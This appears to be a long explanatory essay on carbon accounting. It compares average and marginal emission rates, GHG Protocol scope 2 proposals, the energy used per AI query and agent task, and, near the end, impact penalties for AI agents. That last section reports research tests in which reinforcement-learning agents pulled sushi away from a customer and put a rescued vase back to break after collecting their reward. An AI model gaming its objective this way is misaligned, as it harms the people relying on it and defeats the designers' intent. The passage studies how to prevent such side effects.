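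Moving tasks between regions worked much better than delaying them. When Chen and Zong gave every region identical processors, so that differences in efficiency played no part, moving tasks still cut emissions by 27.5%, while delaying them cut emissions by about 2%. But tasks waited longer to start, about two minutes on average with mixed processors, compared with half a second under the fastest rule.

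Chen and Zong didn't run the simulation with average data, so it can't show how much better marginal data would do. The savings also can't simply be scaled up, because their 260 GPUs would draw well under a megawatt, too little to change which power plant is marginal. On the grid in the table, only 100 MW of coal capacity is idle at night. If a huge data centre moved 200 MWh from evening to night, coal would supply the first 100 MWh and gas the rest. Emissions would rise by 55 t, half the increase calculated from the marginal rates.

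They also use WattTime's rates to judge where companies have built their data centres, and conclude that half of the 140 cloud sites they studied are on grids with medium-high or very high carbon intensity. The rates are less suitable for this purpose, because a data centre stays in place for many years and its owner needs the long-run rate. On these figures, Sweden's marginal rate is 787 g per kWh, slightly worse than Germany's 775 g, although Sweden generates nearly all of its electricity from hydro, nuclear and wind. Long-run rates might rank the two countries differently.

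### Should schedulers stop using marginal intensity?

Wiesner and Kao argue that marginal intensity is unsuitable for carbon accounting, where companies need figures that an auditor can check. Electricity Maps gave similar reasons for dropping its marginal signal, but said such figures might eventually be useful outside corporate reporting. Wiesner and Kao go further, arguing that marginal intensity is also a poor guide for shifting electricity demand.

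One proposed alternative to the marginal signal is excess power, meaning electricity that the grid could supply but would otherwise waste. In an example grid with solar, coal and gas, there is too much solar power from about 8 in the morning until 2:30 in the afternoon, and both signals encourage people to use it. But between 3 and 8 in the morning, the coal plants also produce too much because they can't reduce their output quickly enough. The marginal signal discourages consumption then because a fossil-fuel plant is at the margin, even though extra demand would burn no extra coal.

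This is a good criticism of estimates that identify a marginal plant and look up its emissions, but it doesn't count against the marginal effect itself. If the coal plants will burn the same amount whatever anyone does, one more kWh of demand adds no emissions, so the correct marginal intensity is zero. Wiesner and Kao say that what matters to a consumer is whether more consumption can be met without more fossil-fuel generation, and that is a question about marginal effects.

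Their other argument is stronger. A figure for excess power shows how much demand can move before another plant takes over, which a marginal rate does not. If the grid has 50 MWh to spare, a scheduler can add 50 MWh of work and stop. California's grid operator already publishes hourly curtailment by source and cause, and Great Britain, Australia and parts of continental Europe publish comparable data. For other grids, Wiesner and Kao think outside firms could estimate curtailment from the plants' planned and actual output.

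But a scheduler can't use excess power as a guide when there is none. On the grid in the table, excess power would be zero in both hours, so the scheduler would have no reason to prefer gas at 450 g to coal at 1,000 g. Wiesner and Kao suggest further signals that could help in some of these cases, such as electricity prices where they vary by location, and measures that account for battery losses.

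Defenders of marginal signals reply that a scheduler needs an estimate of what its choice will change. Chen and Zong call average intensity a static, attributional measure and cite comparisons in which it led to poor scheduling choices. In *Ichnos+*, a tool for estimating the footprint of workflows, West, Moawad and colleagues (2026) call marginal intensity preferable in theory for measuring the effect of shifting demand, but note that average data are easier to get. Wiesner and Kao themselves accept that averages hide how grids operate and that marginal metrics are clearly needed. The disagreement is mostly about whether today's marginal estimates are good enough.

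That depends on how much emission rates differ between the available hours or places. On the grid in the table, estimates that were wrong by 250 g in each hour would still correctly rank gas in the evening ahead of coal at night. When the true rates are close, as they seem to have been for the two German workflows, a small error can reverse the ranking, but choosing the wrong hour then adds very little to emissions.

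## How do reporting standards use both kinds of number?

Unlike a scheduler's comparison of particular hours, a company's annual emissions report covers thousands of past decisions at once. Its readers want to know what share of the world's emissions the company should be held responsible for. LCA researchers disagree about whether consequences alone can determine that share. The organization behind one of the most widely used sets of reporting rules is trying to include both kinds of figure in one report.

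### Responsibility without a decision

Weidema and colleagues argued in *Attributional or consequential life cycle assessment* (2018) that responsibility is about consequences you can change. A socially responsible company must therefore answer for what its decisions cause, and may choose to take responsibility for the rest of its supply chain as well. Suppose a bakery can spend $10,000 to cut either 5 t of emissions from its own ovens or 50 t at an unrelated laundry. On their view, it should pay for the cut at the laundry, because the best action is the most cost-effective improvement, wherever that is.

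Brander, Burritt and Christ (2019), in *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, replied that companies need both methods. They agreed that only a consequential assessment is suitable for judging a decision, but they didn't think it could also be used to set targets or establish what a company is responsible for.

Targets that divide a global carbon budget among companies only work if the companies' emissions add up to the total. In an example from Brander and colleagues, four producers supply a market with 45 units and emit 315 kg of CO2 between them. Only the dirtiest producer can expand, at 10 kg per unit, so counting all 45 units at that marginal rate gives 450 kg. If the budget were 315 kg, the companies would appear to have overshot it by 43% even though they had met it exactly.

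Their other objection is that a consequential assessment needs a decision to assess. On Weidema's view, a company is also responsible for what it fails to do, but it can't assess every action it could take, and it isn't excused for failing to think of one. Some responsibilities also come with a role rather than a decision. Parents are always responsible for their children, and Brander and colleagues think a producer may have a similar duty of care for its supply chain.

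Brander and colleagues connect this with moral philosophy, building on a parallel that Ekvall and others drew in 2005. Duty-based ethics judges an action by whether it follows a rule, such as Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means, while consequence-based ethics judges it by its results, giving everyone's interests equal weight. Similarly, an attributional study uses a rule to decide which processes belong to a product, while a consequential study includes whatever the decision changes. Critics have long complained that consequence-based ethics is too demanding, because people could always be doing something better. Brander and colleagues see the same weakness in consequential accounting.

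The proposed solution, called coupled accounting, has two steps. A company first uses an attributional account to decide which impacts to manage and to set targets for them. Before acting on a target, it uses a consequential assessment to check how the action would change total impacts.

Suppose a food company buys wild fish caught by bottom trawling, which damages the sea floor. Its attributional account includes the trawling, and the company sets a target of halving that impact within two years. Switching to farmed fish would cut the trawling impact in its own account to zero. But according to the consequential assessment, other companies would probably buy the wild fish, so the trawling would continue. The company therefore works with the trawler's owner to fit less damaging gear.

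If every buyer kept an attributional account, the wild fish would move to another company's account and the total would not improve. The first company's report would still look like a success, so it needs the second step.

The argument about targets is convincing, but the one about roles is weaker. Weidema could accept that nobody can compare every possible action, and treat the supply chain as a sensible place to start looking. The attributional account would then be useful without making the company responsible for trawling that it can't affect. Brander and colleagues partly adopt this view when they suggest screening out impacts that the company can't influence, since what it can influence depends on the consequences of its actions.

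Weidema and colleagues also argue that responsibility is "not a conserved quantity like mass", because several parties can each be fully responsible for the same harm. Brander and colleagues answer that corporate accounting already allows for this by sorting emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from facilities the company controls, scope 2 covers those from generating the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all others in its value chain. A power station's emissions are scope 1 for its owner and scope 2 for its customers, so both take responsibility for them. Adding up only scope 1 across all companies still gives roughly the total emissions.

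Coupled accounting doesn't settle what a company should do if it can cut either 10 t inside its attributional account or 50 t outside it. One existing option is to publish a gross figure for the account and a net figure that subtracts savings made elsewhere, but the people now rewriting the corporate rules have advised against this subtraction.

### Two ways to report the same electricity

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which publishes the standards that define the three scopes, is a partnership between two non-profits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Since 2015 its guidance has required companies to report scope 2 emissions by a location-based method, which uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. Where companies can buy electricity from a particular source, they must also report by a market-based method, which is based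 on their electricity contracts. These contracts often involve certificates, tradable records that a generator produced a certain amount of clean electricity.

Suppose a company uses 100 of the 1,000 kWh that the hydro-and-gas grid from the first section delivers in an hour. Its location-based emissions are 20 kg, at the grid average of 200 g per kWh. If it buys certificates for 100 kWh of hydro, its market-based emissions are zero. Switching everything off would cut the grid's emissions by 50 kg, at the marginal rate of 500 g per kWh. Buying the certificates doesn't cut them at all, because the dams can't generate any more.

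Market-based figures can still add up to the total. Once the company has claimed 100 kWh of hydro, the users of the other 900 kWh have to report all 200 kg, or 222 g per kWh. This rate is called the residual mix. If they use the grid average instead, they report only 180 kg, and 20 kg goes uncounted.

GHG Protocol has proposed that companies stop using the grid average in the market-based method. Where no residual mix is available, they would have to use a fossil-fuel rate for any electricity they haven't matched with a clean source. On this grid that rate could be 500 g. The other users would then report 450 kg, more than twice what the grid emits, so the shares would no longer add up to the grid's total. The rule would give those users a strong reason to buy certificates.

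Another proposal would limit each company to its share of the clean power that the law requires or the public pays for. If the dams are publicly funded, a company that uses a tenth of the electricity could claim only a tenth of the hydro, which is 60 kWh. Gas would supply its other 40 kWh, so its market-based figure would be 20 kg, the same as its location-based one.

### Matching purchases hour by hour

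The most disputed proposals concern when and where the clean electricity is generated. Companies now usually match certificates to their consumption over a whole year, and the generator can be anywhere in a national or even multi-country market. Under the proposals, large organizations would have to match certificates to consumption hour by hour. The electricity would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the company's grid, a requirement called deliverability.

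GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* gives the example of a retailer that uses electricity at all hours but buys only solar certificates. Suppose such a retailer uses 100 kWh every hour, or 2,400 kWh a day, and a solar farm generates the same amount in eight hours, at 300 kWh an hour. With annual matching, the retailer reports zero emissions. With hourly matching, solar covers only 800 kWh, and the remaining 1,600 kWh add about 355 kg a day at a residual mix of 222 g per kWh. To report zero again, the retailer would have to buy, for example, evening wind power or solar power stored in batteries.

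Hourly matching is still attributional. It ties the retailer's share more closely to the electricity available when the retailer was using power, but it doesn't measure whether the purchase led anyone to generate more. If the solar farm is ten years old and would run anyway, buying its certificates leads to no extra generation under either rule. GHG Protocol argues that the proposal would make the accounting more accurate and that hourly prices would reward clean power when it is scarce. It also acknowledges research in which annual matching was effective and cheaper in some places.

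GHG Protocol consulted the public from October 2025 to January 2026 and published the results on 29 July 2026. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) counts nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries and reports low support for hourly matching as proposed. Opposition was strongest among companies and industry groups. Reporting programmes and data providers were more favourable, and NGOs and academics were split. Deliverability had somewhat more support, and its supporters were the largest group among NGOs, academics, government institutions and consultants.

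Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, and NGOs and academics sent 13%. The result is therefore better evidence of how the proposals would be received by the companies that have to follow them than of whether the proposals would cut emissions.

Many respondents on both sides said they wanted market-based reporting to help clean up the grid, but they disagreed about how it could. Some argued that simple rules encourage more companies to buy clean power, while strict ones drive buyers away. Others were more concerned with what the purchases pay for, and wanted companies to get credit only for clean power that matches their use in time and place. Some respondents would also limit claims to newer projects.

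These are predictions about what a rule would change, and both could be partly right. Suppose that under the present rules companies buy certificates for 100 TWh a year, and 10% of that, or 10 TWh, leads to new clean generation. If strict rules raise the fraction to 30%, they lead to more new generation as long as companies still buy more than about 33 TWh. Nobody knows the real values. Akamai's *Navigating the Future of Scope 2* credits corporate buying with contracts for over 100 GW of clean power in the United States since the guidance appeared, but that doesn't show how much developers would have built anyway.

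Most respondents supported exempting smaller organizations and protecting existing contracts, but some thought these concessions would weaken the rule too much, while others thought the rule would still discourage buyers. GHG Protocol's Independent Standards Board responded in July by asking for further work on several market-based approaches, each reflecting a different theory of change. If companies on one grid can choose between these approaches, their shares may not add up to the grid's total emissions, just as the heat-and-power plant's shares didn't add up when its customers used different allocation rules.

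### Who gains from which rule?

Google has lobbied for hourly and regional matching, and it already buys electricity that way. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (November 2026) reports that Google has taken part in every monthly auction of hourly certificates in a market covering the US Mid-Atlantic grid. Trading there grew by 437% in a year, though from a very small base. If such matching became compulsory, Google would have a head start, but it would also face more competition for evening certificates, which already cost more than others.

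Schneider Electric, which advises companies on buying renewable power, opposes making the rule compulsory. Mike Nolan, a director there, told pv magazine in *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026) that most of Schneider's clients lack the staff and software for hourly matching. He also objected that companies could no longer pool demand from several regions in one contract. Schneider would lose business if its clients stopped signing contracts, although complicated rules also create work for advisers.

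Apple and Amazon have joined Schneider in warning that tougher rules would slow the corporate energy transition, according to *Apple Amazon Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol*. Under the proposal, companies that have paid for wind or solar farms on distant grids would probably have to report higher emissions, unless the protection for existing contracts covered them. Akamai, which runs computing equipment at more than 4,300 locations, wants to keep monthly, quarterly or yearly matching while grids are changing, which would spare it from tracking hourly data at all those sites. Data providers would have more to sell under the proposal.

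This is a reason to care about who writes the rules, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong. In October 2026 a coalition of civil-society organizations published principles for corporate standards, including balanced participation and safeguards against conflicts of interest. WRI welcomed them in its *STATEMENT* (2026).

### Reporting shares and effects separately

GHG Protocol is revising scope 2 and also working on how companies should report the effects of their actions. GHG Management Institute's *Paradigm shift to multi statement GHG reporting* (2025) proposed replacing the single corporate inventory with four separate statements. In its *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026), GHG Protocol considers a similar structure.

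The physical inventory would contain the company's share of emissions based on physical flows, and the market-based inventory its share based on contracts. Both are attributional. An impact statement would contain consequential estimates of how the company's actions changed global emissions, compared with a baseline without those actions. The fourth statement would contain indicators not measured in tonnes of CO2, such as money spent on climate projects.

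Suppose a company uses 1,000 MWh a year on the hydro-and-gas grid. It signs a contract that allows a developer to build a wind farm on a distant grid, where the farm's 1,000 MWh a year displaces coal power at 1,000 g per kWh. Nobody else buys certificates on the company's own grid, so the residual mix there equals the average.

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory | 200 t |
| Market-based inventory, present rules, both grids in one market | 0 t |
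| Market-based inventory, with deliverability | 200 t |
| Impact statement, wind farm contract | 1,000 t avoided |

If the company subtracted the avoided emissions from its physical inventory, it would report minus 800 t, which is neither a share nor an effect. The company's electricity use adds 500 t because gas plants meet the demand, so using the electricity and signing the contract together reduce emissions by 500 t. GHG Protocol (2026) advises companies that want to start early to report the three kinds of emissions figures separately, "without netting between categories".

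In this example, an impact statement could mislead if the company reported the 1,000 t that its wind farm avoids but left out the 500 t that its electricity use adds. The white paper's definition of an action includes buying and consuming products, so the 500 t could belong in the statement too. But as of March 2026, the working group hadn't decided whether the statement would be compulsory. The statement also can't cover everything a company does, so somebody will have to choose which decisions to include. Brander and colleagues raised this difficulty about starting from consequences.

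The calculation is also in dispute. GHG Protocol ran a separate consultation on consequential methods for electricity. *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) summarizes the responses, including those on how to weight the "operating margin" against the "build margin", which correspond roughly to the short-run and long-run margins. If the operating margin is 500 g per kWh and the build margin is 150 g, a wind farm that generates 1,000 MWh avoids 500 t when only the operating margin is used, but 325 t when the two are weighted equally.

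The Center for Resource Solutions, a non-profit that certifies renewable power, complained that the draft didn't make clear which kind of impact it was measuring or why, but otherwise welcomed the work (CRS 2026). The renewable energy trade group ACORE (2026) supports a consequential method, but not as a justification for requiring hourly matching in scope 2. Its members sell clean power, so they gain if companies get credit for avoided emissions without facing stricter rules on the power they buy.

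Some groups had wanted the Marginal Impact Method, a consequential method, to go to consultation. In reply to a complaint, GHG Protocol (2025) denied having implied that it would.

IETA, a trade association for emissions trading, argues that the market-based inventory should include reductions bought through carbon markets and count them as attributional outcomes (IETA, 2026). That would make carbon credits more valuable to buyers, who could use them to lower their headline emissions figure. But a carbon credit represents a reduction against a baseline, so counting one would put a consequential estimate back into an attributional account.

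Preliminary feedback shows strong support for separate statements. GHG Protocol and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) plan to combine their corporate standards, consult on a full draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the combined standard in the fourth quarter of 2028. According to Mondaq's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards*, the first part of the standard will cover general requirements and the physical inventory, and the second will cover actions and market instruments.

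GHG Protocol lets regulators and target-setting programmes decide how to use the figures, and some are acting before 2028. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, as Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*. Companies could therefore have to publish their hourly match even if GHG Protocol never requires them to use it to calculate their emissions.

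In California, a federal appeals court ruled on 9 November 2026 that the state could require large companies to report scopes 1 and 2, but it blocked the scope 3 requirement for now. Simpson Thacher (2026), a law firm, explains that the court treated scope 1 and 2 disclosures as commercial speech, which the state has more freedom to regulate. The ruling won't change much for the biggest companies, since about 82% of S&P 500 companies already report both scopes using the GHG Protocol's methods. But it limits how far legal responsibility extends along the supply chain, so a large food company in California has to report emissions from the fuel its own vans burn but not from the fuel its suppliers' trawlers burn.

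## How much does one more AI query add?

From 2027, the European Union's revised reporting standards ask large companies to report, where it applies, the emissions from the cloud computing and data-centre services they buy. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) places AI queries under that heading. Most buyers leave them out or estimate them from the amount they spent, and the spending-based estimates are 1.7 to 12.3 times the physical estimate. Dividing a data centre's energy by the number of queries it answers gives a better estimate of each query's average share. But that average doesn't measure what a company would save by sending one query fewer, because the same machine answers many queries at once.

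### Sharing a batch

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read from memory the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. It can use the same reading for all the requests it is handling, so operators group requests into a batch. Each step then produces one more token for every request in the batch, and new requests join as others finish.

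Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, measured the energy a small model used per step on one Nvidia H100 chip. A step took 2.66 joules (J) with one request in the batch and 9.15 J with 256, and the energy rose in nearly a straight line between them. The table uses that line to fill in the middle rows.

| Requests in the batch | Energy per step | Average share | Added by one more request |
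|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 J | 2.66 J | 0.025 J |
| 8 | 2.84 J | 0.35 J | 0.025 J |
| 64 | 4.26 J | 0.067 J | 0.025 J |
| 256 | 9.15 J | 0.036 J | 0.025 J |

The average share is about 14 times the marginal effect when the batch holds eight requests, but only 1.4 times when it holds 256. The gap is therefore large mainly when the machine is nearly empty.

Requests also differ in length, which makes the energy harder to divide. One batch of eight requests used 1,324 J and included a request with a long prompt and a short answer. Dividing the energy by tokens, weighted the way AI companies price them, assigns that request 356 J. Its Shapley value is 127 J, which here is its own energy plus an equal part of the shared energy of every step it takes part in. The measurements imply that removing it would have saved only about 75 J, because the other seven needed the weights anyway. The savings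 from removing each request on its own add up to about 250 J, or 19% of the total, so marginal figures would leave most of the batch's energy unassigned, as they did for the flight.

A request's share also depends on the other requests in its batch. When Luo and colleagues put the same 32 requests into a batch of 256, the requests' Shapley values fell to between 29% and 86% of what they had been in a batch of 32.

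The answer also depends on which energy is divided. The group's earlier paper, *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), subtracts the power that a chip draws when idle and assigns it to no request. The later paper includes that power for the time the chip is busy, and it makes up 24–46% of the energy. The two papers therefore give different answers, even though both use Shapley values and so apply the same fairness principle.

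### When the server fills up

Some of the same group measured a whole server, with two chips running a larger model, in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026). When requests increased from one to eight per second, output rose from 401 to 1,449 tokens per second, but the server's power rose only from 1,185 to 1,354 W. Each extra token therefore took about 0.16 J, while the average at the busier rate was 0.93 J. The ordinary processors and memory drew almost the same power throughout.

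When the researchers doubled the requests again, to 16 per second, output rose by just 3% because the server was full. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes this as the point at which adding requests stops reducing the energy used per token. One common limit is memory, since the chip has to store a processed form of every conversation it is working on.

Further requests must then wait, unless the operator starts another instance (a running copy of the model) on another server. If operators add servers in proportion to demand, the expected effect of a token is again about 0.93 J, by the same reasoning as for added flights.

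But operators size their data centres for the busiest hours. A query at 4 a.m. has almost no chance of causing the operator to buy a new server, so 0.16 J per token is probably about right for it. A query at the daily peak can have an expected effect above the average, because a server bought for the peak also draws power overnight, when it is half idle.

### What Google measured

Google published the most complete measurement of a working AI service in August 2025. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. A narrower count, closer to earlier studies, gives 0.10 Wh. It leaves out the host machines, idle machines and data-centre overheads, which together use 0.10 Wh, and covers only the most efficient tenth of data centres, which lowers the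 figure by another 0.04 Wh.

The table lists Google's breakdown and two burdens not counted in the 0.24 Wh. The last three columns give a rough judgement of whether one more query changes each item.

| Component | Per prompt | Within an hour | Within a year | Over a building programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 Wh | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
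| Idle reserve machines | 0.02 Wh | No | If the operator enlarges the reserve | Yes |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | In step with the rows above | In step with the rows above | In step with the rows above |
| Making the hardware | Outside the figure | No | If the operator orders more | Yes |
| Training the model | Outside the figure | No | Hardly | Perhaps, through later models |

One more query has only an expected effect on what an operator buys, since most single queries change nothing. Within an hour, the operator can use only the machines it already has. Within a year, it can add servers, and over a building programme it decides how many data centres to build based on how much use it expects.

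Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is an average share. For each model behind the assistant, the team divided the energy used over a day or more by the number of prompts served in that time. It then ranked the models by energy per prompt and used the average for the model that served the median prompt. A few prompts use far more energy than the rest, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably underestimate the assistant's total.

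The emissions figure also depends on an accounting choice. Google reports 0.03 g of CO2-equivalent per prompt, including about 0.01 g for making the hardware. It uses the market-based method, which assigns its electricity 94 g per kWh. Using the location-based rate for the same year, 345 g per kWh, would raise the total to about 0.09 g per prompt. Neither rate is the marginal one, which would reflect how power plants respond to added demand.

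Other estimates for ordinary chat are similar. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, puts the median query at 0.31 Wh for large, well-run systems. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates and found that five for standard chat services fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Only one of the 134, Google's, fully counts the energy used by idle machines.

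### Mistral's total and its "marginal" figure

The French company Mistral AI published a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2 in July 2025. The company's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives a total of 20,400 t of CO2-equivalent as of January 2025 and a "marginal" 1.14 g for a 400-token response from its assistant. The total equals the emissions from about 18 billion such responses.

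It isn't entirely clear whether the total covers only training or also use. Mistral lists it as the footprint of training but adds that it applies "after 18 months of usage", and The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* treats it as including both. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* attributes 85.5% of the emissions to model development and use together, without separating the two.

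Mistral seems to use "marginal" to mean the footprint of a response without a share of training. Its 1.14 g is not a marginal effect in the sense of a consequential assessment, because Mistral's figures include emissions from manufacturing servers, which one more response doesn't change in the short run. The 1.14 g is about 38 times Google's 0.03 g, but the ratio is a poor comparison of the two services, because Mistral used location-based accounting for electricity and specified a response length, while Google did neither.

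### Spreading the training over more queries

Suppose training a model emits 20,000 tonnes and each response adds 1 gram, round numbers of the same order as Mistral's. An attributional account can divide the training emissions among all the responses the model ever gives.

| Responses | Training share of each | Average per response | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 g | 21 g | 21,000 t |
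| 10 billion | 2 g | 3 g | 30,000 t |
| 100 billion | 0.2 g | 1.2 g | 120,000 t |

From the first row to the last, the average falls by 94%, while total emissions rise almost sixfold because each added response still emits 1 g.

Mistral suggests that companies also track the fraction of a model's life-cycle impacts that comes from use, to make sure that training is "amortized, and not wasted". In the example, that fraction rises from 5% to 83%. Tracking it is a sensible way to find models that took a lot of resources to train but that nobody uses. As a target, however, it would reward a company for every extra query, useful or not.

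Llopis-Garcia spreads the footprint of training over all the tokens a model serves in its lifetime. The analyst has to forecast that number from the model's daily traffic and expected retirement date, and also has to decide what counts as training. Llopis-Garcia's main figure includes only the final training runs that companies disclose. Counting all the development work, including earlier experiments, raises the footprint per token to between 1.5 and 2.9 times that figure. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), training an earlier model, BLOOM, emitted 24.7 t if one counts only the power added by the computation, and 50.5 t if one also counts idle power and upstream emissions.

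A model's training is already finished when somebody decides whether to send it a query, so the query doesn't add to the emissions from that training. Heavy use could still lead a company to train a larger successor, but dividing past training emissions by past queries doesn't measure that effect.

### Long agent tasks

When an AI agent works on a task, such as fixing a bug, it calls the model many times and rereads a growing record of its work. Bahi's central estimate for one such task is 150 Wh, about 440 times the energy of a short chat answer, with a range of 60–290 Wh. The estimate is based on one person's logs and assumed values for energy per token. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about the energy needed to reread stored text, which no provider discloses. As of late 2026, no provider had published any measurements for agents.

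Luo and colleagues ran 50 coding tasks one at a time on the two-chip server described above, and each took about 2,989 kJ, or 830 Wh. The agent had the whole server to itself, so the chips sat idle while it ran tests. Each token of output took 63 times as much energy as it did when the same server was fully loaded with chat requests. At the fully loaded rate, the same output would have taken about 13 Wh. Coding tasks on a shared service would probably take more than that, because they involve rereading more text than chat requests do, but the comparison shows how much of the 830 Wh came from running the tasks alone.

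According to the Microsoft study, agents and long reasoning also use more energy partly because a server can handle fewer of these requests at once. An agent that fills a server's memory can therefore push several chat requests onto another machine. Dividing energy by tokens can miss this effect.

The functional unit matters more for agents than for chat, because an agent may finish a task and still get it wrong. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes dividing energy by the number of successes. In its tests, one Mistral model completed every task but succeeded at only 76% of them, so its energy per completed task was about a quarter lower than its energy per success.

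A consequential assessment would also account for what the person would have done without the AI. A query that saves 20 minutes on a 50 W laptop avoids about 17 Wh, far more than the 0.24 Wh it uses, but only if the person then switches the laptop off. Nobody seems to have published a full assessment of this kind for an AI service. The accounting frameworks that appeared in 2026, such as Llopis-Garcia's and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), give buyers methods for calculating their share. Chen and Zong used marginal rates to simulate where and when AI tasks should run, but took the number of tasks as given.

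### Why total demand is not marginal

Bahi calculates that one billion chat messages a day, at 0.34 Wh each, need about 14 MW of continuous power. If a billion people each sent 20 chat queries and delegated ten agent tasks a day, this use would require about 63 GW, close to the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi offers this as an illustration of scale rather than a forecast.

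The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and that use by AI-focused centres grew by 50%. It projects that all data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, which would add an average of 53 GW of demand.

Data centres would still use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, but they are concentrated in a few places. According to the IEA, a large AI data centre can draw more than 100 MW, as much as 100,000 households use, and the largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households do. At the same rate per household, that is about 2,000 MW. The wind, coal and gas grid used earlier to compare night and evening had 1,200 MW of plants, so it couldn't supply a data centre that size without new ones.

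So the data centre's effect is incremental, even though each query's is marginal, and it depends on what companies build in response. The IEA expects large data centres to trigger new generation and grid investment where they are built. Some US developers, tired of waiting for grid connections, plan to burn gas on site. The IEA thinks 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants could power data centres by 2030, mostly in the US, and calculates that reliable supply requires 30–70% more on-site capacity than demand.

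### Cheaper queries and more of them

The energy used per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, according to the IEA. Google's median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, mostly because of better models. Total consumption still rose because more people used AI and many turned to tasks that use more energy, such as making videos and running agents.

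If energy per task falls by 90%, the total rises only if people do more than ten times as many tasks. For electricity use to rise by 50%, as it did at AI-focused data centres in 2025, they would have to do 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. (This is only a rough guide, because those centres also train models.)

Lower costs can cause some of this growth, an effect economists call rebound. Improvements that save energy usually also let a chip answer more queries per hour, so the provider can charge less or offer more for the same price. They can also make new uses affordable. If an agent task that takes 150 Wh today had needed 33 times as much, or about 5 kWh, few people would have run ten a day.

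A rising total doesn't prove that efficiency gains increased electricity use, though. Suppose AI used 100 TWh last year, energy per task has since fallen by 90%, and people now do 15 times as many tasks, so AI uses 150 TWh. If better models and marketing would have doubled the number of tasks even without the efficiency gain, AI would otherwise have used 200 TWh, and the gain saved 50 TWh. If the number of tasks would have grown by only 20%, AI would otherwise have used 120 TWh, and the gain added 30 TWh. Measured use is 150 TWh in both cases. The IEA reports that users grew threefold and revenue fivefold in a year, but those figures don't show how much of the growth came from lower costs.

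## How should many AI instances on one resource be scored?

Suppose 30,000 instances of an AI model are working on separate jobs, and each sends one request to the same online archive on the same day. The archive can handle 20,000 requests a day. Above that it still answers every request, but the load corrupts its index, causing 60,000 units of damage, measured on the same scale as the benefit of a request. If any one instance had not sent its request, the archive would have received 29,999 and its index would still have been corrupted, so each instance's marginal effect on the damage is zero. Each instance's average share of the damage is 2 units, and the whole fleet's effect is 60,000 units.

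To discourage such damage, a developer could subtract any of these three figures from an instance's score. For about a decade, AI researchers have designed penalties for side effects, but mostly for single agents.

### What an impact penalty compares

A reinforcement-learning agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward usually covers only the task. If a robot's reward depends on how fast it crosses a room, it gains by walking through a vase that stands in the way. An impact penalty lowers the agent's score for side effects like this one, so that the designer doesn't have to list every object the robot might break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

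task reward − β × deviation from a baseline.

The baseline is the state of the world against which the actual one is compared, the deviation measures how far apart the two are, and β sets how much the deviation counts. Suppose breaking the vase saves time worth 1, the broken vase is a deviation of 2, and β is 3. The penalty is then 3 × 2 = 6, so the robot does better by walking around the vase. An agent that earns 50 for making an omelette will still break the eggs, because the reward outweighs a penalty of that size.

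The most obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. With two of their three deviation measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt because a customer eating it would have been an irreversible change from that state.

Another option is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as a deviation for as long as it stayed intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

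The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems. It compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the program also simulates both outcomes forward with the agent inactive. The tests used tiny grid worlds, and the program had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing.

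Krakovna's team measured deviation by relative reachability, which is the loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state, averaged over all states. In a world with ten states, an action that cuts the agent off from three states it could have reached from the baseline has a deviation of 0.3. Breaking a hundred vases therefore gets a larger penalty than breaking one. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives both the same maximum penalty.

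Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalized this into attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task, and the penalty is

the sum, over these goals, of |value attainable after acting − value attainable after doing nothing|.

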